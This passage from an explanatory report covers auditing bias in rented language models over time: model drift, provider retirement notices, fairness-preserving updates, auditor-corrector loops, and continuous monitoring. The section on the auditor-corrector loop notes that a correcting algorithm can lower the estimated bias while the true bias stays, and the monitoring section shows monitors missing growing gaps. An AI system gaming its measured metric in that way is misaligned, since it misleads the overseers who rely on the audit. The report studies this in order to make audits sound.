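| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

After a year, the elite premium was about four fifths of its original size. A joint test of nine effects, including these five, shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005), but the evidence that the elite premium itself fell is weaker. The fall is statistically significant after adjusting for nine tests if every request counts as independent (p = 0.029), but not if the 36 founder names count as the sample (p = 0.585). The second analysis is the better guide to whether the result would hold for other names.

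Nearly all of the measured fall came from GPT-4.1's premium for Harvard over Utah, which shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. Its premiums for Oxford over Sussex and for Tsinghua over Harbin barely changed. An auditor who tested only the British universities would have reported a stable premium.

Between September and October 2026, GPT-4.1's elite premium changed by 0.01, compared with 0.10 over the previous year. Sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.03 between two runs, so this comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, though a change of 0.10 is still well above sampling error. Over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Facchini retested each model only once, so it is unclear whether this rise was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

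### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can change what users get under the same model name. In one, version drift, the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for example with new infrastructure, default settings or safety filters. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the infrastructure changes it makes a few times a year can alter a model's output.

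Product drift occurs when a model's name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would not have known.

Facchini interprets the change in GPT-4.1 as version drift, but cannot rule out that OpenAI replaced the model without saying so, because the 2025 records don't include which model answered each request. Either way, the 2025 audit's figures no longer describe the model available as GPT-4.1.

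A replacement model can also express a bias differently. The table compares DeepSeek's original model with its successor.

| Gap between elite and other founders | DeepSeek-V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of founders funded | 7 points | 33 points |
| Average amount among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

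The overall gap more than doubled because the new model funded about 91 percent of founders with an elite degree, up from 62 percent, while the share of other founders it funded barely changed. Among founders who received funding, the gap in amounts fell by more than two thirds, so a fund that measured only those amounts would have reported an improvement. This resembles displacement, although nobody had made a correction.

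Mistral's replacement model had a larger elite premium than its predecessor in Cohen's d (0.51, up from 0.23) but a smaller one in euros (€19,691, down from €24,084). The amounts it offered varied much less, so the smaller gap in euros was larger relative to the spread. A re-audit of a rented model should therefore report the gap in the original units as well as any standardised measure.

### When an audit result expires

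According to Facchini's theory, called evidence anchoring, how long an audit result stays current depends on who controls changes to the model and whether the bias is specific to that model or shared by a class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar data. If the bias is shared and an outside provider controls the model, the bias can persist while the evidence about its size goes out of date.

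The elite premium fits this theory well. In October 2026 it was positive and statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This result supports the theory more strongly than the first two rounds do, because Facchini developed the theory after seeing those rounds' results but fixed the predicted direction of the premium before the October round. Other effects were less durable, such as GPT-4.1's premium for French names, which had disappeared within a year. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a bias in one model will appear in the next.

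Mistral's premium was 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another, so an auditor who switched pitches between rounds could report a large change even if the model had stayed the same. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of this difference may have come from changes during the run.

Facchini also examined how much warning providers give before they retire a model.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice for a model in the study |
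|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |

These notice periods apply to ordinary released models, and providers often give less notice for previews. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and providers can edit the documentation that contains the notice periods. One person classified these documents with help from a language model, so the details are worth checking again.

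Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models to see whether a bias is likely to survive the next replacement. Alternatively, regulators could require providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model in every response. A company using the model would record the model's identity and treat a retirement notice or a redirect as a reason to audit again. It would also keep the exact prompt and the rules for measuring the outcome.

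Better records would expose most product drift but might miss version drift. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed in five weeks although every response carried the same model name, so only another test could have revealed the change. A company can avoid much of the problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where it decides when anything changes.

### Crediting a correction with the change

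Facchini's study shows how much a gap can change when the company using the model has done nothing. It did not test a correction, so it cannot show whether one would still work after a model update. It also does not establish that the elite premium is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and an investor might have good reasons to consider it.

Suppose that in early 2026 a fund told GPT-4.1 to ignore founders' universities, then repeated its audit that September. The first two figures below are close to Facchini's results, and the third is invented.

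| Date and prompt | Elite premium |
|---|---|
| September 2025, old prompt | €17,000 |
| September 2026, old prompt | €13,000 |
| September 2026, new prompt | €11,000 |

A before-and-after comparison would suggest a €6,000 reduction from the instruction, but running both prompts on the same day shows a reduction of only €2,000. The fund can run this same-day test even if the provider has replaced the model, because the test measures whether the instruction helps with the model now in use. If the provider made the correction by retraining, the auditor would need access to the old model for a similar test. Providers could keep retired models available to auditors for this.

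Retraining can also change a disparity by itself. Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024) simulated settings such as loan approval, where a model's decisions determine what data it can learn from. For example, a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In the simulations, continuous retraining could reduce discrimination over time, but people who overrode the model could prevent this and even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

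These are simulations, so they don't show how often human review has this effect in real banks. But a lender that introduces a corrected model, regular retraining and human review together will struggle to tell which of them changed the gap. It could separate their effects by introducing them at different times in different randomly chosen branches.

### Which updates preserve an audited gap?

Facchini proposes repeating the audit when the model changes. Ajarra and Basu ask whether an auditor could instead identify some safe changes in advance. The auditor would need a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the operator might switch to, such as neural networks of a certain design, but would not need to know how the current model works.

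The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates, then looks for permitted models whose gap is within a set tolerance of that estimate. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. The example below uses a tolerance of 1 point and an invented lender with a gap of 8 points.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Size of gap (points) | Preserves the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
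| Current model | 50% | 42% | 8 | – |
| Update 1 | 56% | 48% | 8 | Yes |
| Update 2 | 50% | 47% | 3 | No |
| Update 3 | 20% | 12% | 8 | Yes |
| Update 4 | 42% | 50% | 8 | Yes |

Update 2 falls outside the prospect class because it reduces the gap. Update 3 qualifies even though it rejects most applicants. Update 4 qualifies even though it reverses which group is worse off, because the measure does not depend on the gap's direction. The method is therefore most useful after a re-audit has confirmed that a correction worked, when the operator wants to keep the gap small. A regulator using it should also set limits on each group's approval rate.

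The main theoretical result concerns how many decisions the auditor has to see. In simplified form,

decisions needed ≈ constant × SP dimension / tolerance².

SP stands for statistical parity, which means equal selection rates. The SP dimension measures how many different ways the permitted models can treat the two groups. If it is infinite, no finite sample is enough for a reliable audit. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

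A wider range of permitted models requires more data because if an auditor checks a thousand models on a small sample, some will appear to preserve the gap by luck. For a finite list, the required sample grows slowly with the number of models. In Ajarra and Basu's formula, going from 10 permitted models to 1,000 increases the sample by about 60 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Measuring a gap is also simpler than reconstructing a model. With one applicant from group A and two from group B, there are eight possible sets of yes-or-no decisions but only five possible gaps, from −100 to 100 points in steps of 50. Ajarra and Basu's example with three people also reduces eight patterns to five. In practice, though, measuring a gap may not take many fewer decisions than learning a model, because the formulas for the number needed are similar.

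The experiment tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of school students, with a simple model as the original and more complex ones as possible updates. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was wrong by about 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 points for the students. Both errors exceed the experiment's half-point tolerance, so an auditor working to that tolerance would need more data.

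The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. An update that preserves a lender's gap among this year's applicants may not preserve it among next year's. A company that rents its model also does not know what the next one will be like, because the provider does not tell it. Any audit of a finite number of cases leaves the operator able to change the system later.

### An auditor and a correcting algorithm in a loop

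In *The Fair Game*, Basu and Das (2025) propose auditing and correcting a system continuously. One algorithm, the auditor, queries the model and estimates its bias. A second algorithm uses that estimate to adjust the model or its decisions, and the auditor then measures the bias again. The second algorithm would use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions.

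Their example is hiring software at a multinational company. Applicants change with the economy, and laws on discrimination differ between countries and over time. If the law changes, the company can give the auditor a new fairness measure without redesigning the rest of the loop. The aim is to minimise

average bias = (μ̂₁ + μ̂₂ + … + μ̂_T)/T,

where μ̂_t is the auditor's estimate of bias in period t, and T is the number of periods.

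A gap of 2 points every month for a year has the same average as a gap of 24 points in one month and none in the other eleven, so an operator should also limit the gap in any single period. The correcting algorithm also scores better under the formula by lowering the estimated bias, which may differ from the true bias. If the auditor overlooks a group or a step in the process, nothing in the formula leads the algorithm to protect it.

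Acting on every measurement can create a disparity. Suppose an employer tests 500 people per group each month, so the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The table shows the effect of removing all or part of each measured gap.

| Share of measured gap removed each month | Expected size of a real 10-point gap after three months | Typical gap the loop creates in a fair system |
|---|---|---|
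| 100% | 0 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |

If the system is fair but the auditor measures a gap of 3 points by chance, a full correction creates a real gap of 3 points in the other direction. Smaller corrections create less accidental unfairness but take longer to remove a real gap. Larger samples help with both problems, and they are easy for a large platform to collect but hard for an employer with few applicants.

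Basu and Das describe a framework with open problems but do not test a working system. They conjecture that the loop would settle into a stable state if the fairness measure stayed fixed. If the measure changes, they expect that whether the loop settles will depend on how the measure changes. Human auditors would still investigate individual cases and judge which outcomes are acceptable.

Meta's Variance Reduction System already works in a similar way for housing ads. Outside researchers had to run their own ads to discover that it reduced reach and increased costs, because its measure of success includes neither. Such a system therefore needs an occasional audit that uses a different measure from the one it optimizes.

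### Continuous monitoring or periodic rounds?

In Barcelona, the gap in shortlisting between men and women narrowed over five years without any recorded intervention. Galdón-Clavell argues that a single audit could not have shown this, and recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic independent audits. Monitoring can alert an operator while there is still time to act, and it leaves a record for the next auditor. It also requires suppliers to cooperate with the organisations using their systems. The EU AI Act will make suppliers monitor high-risk systems, but much of the data on who applied and who was shortlisted belongs to those organisations.

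Several tools can do this kind of monitoring. Narla cites Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias on a schedule and sends an alert if the confidence interval falls outside a set range. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues developed monitors that update their estimate after every decision. Some have an error bound that covers all points in time together, like the sequential tests for repeated looks at data. Others have a weaker bound that applies to each point separately, so an operator who watches constantly should expect some estimates to fall outside it.

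An estimate that covers all decisions so far changes slowly after a correction. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions with a gap of 10 points, and a correction then reduces the gap to 2 points. After another 2,000 decisions, the overall estimate is still about 8.7 points. The operator should start a new count on the day of the correction and keep the old figure as the baseline.

Even frequent measurement can detect a growing gap late or miss it. In Narla's simulation, the monitor took seven or eight measurements to flag each of five models whose gaps had begun to grow again. That is about a week with daily measurements, but more than half a year with monthly ones. Another model's gap rose from 1 point to about 13, and the monitor had not flagged it by the end of the simulation.

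*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that monitoring also depends on data that may not exist, such as the correct outcomes or people's ethnicity. Feedback loops are another problem, because a model's decisions affect the data it later receives. A lender that rejects most applicants from one group may discourage other members of that group from applying, and a monitor of approval rates would not count them.

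The Barcelona audit found a gap of this kind. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force but were absent from the agency's data. A monitor comparing shortlisting rates by age would not have raised an alert, because it would have had no rate to calculate for them. Galdón-Clavell noticed their absence by checking the records against official labour statistics, which such a monitor would not have done. Either the agency was failing to reach older people or someone had removed them from the data.

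Periodic audits are better suited than monitoring to this sort of investigation, because an auditor can interview staff, check the labels, add groups the monitor doesn't cover and decide whether the measure still makes sense. Audits are also easier to make independent, since a monitor usually runs on the operator's own systems. The main weakness of audits is the time between rounds, when a provider may replace a model or a correction may stop working.

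For a rented language model, a company can cover much of that time cheaply by repeating a small, fixed test. Facchini's full run of 5,400 requests could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in the elite premium, assuming the requests are independent. A daily test of 540 requests, compared with a full baseline, could detect a change of about 0.23 on the first day and, with ten days of results pooled, a change of 0.10. After an alert, the company would run a full audit, testing its prompts with and without the correction on the same day.
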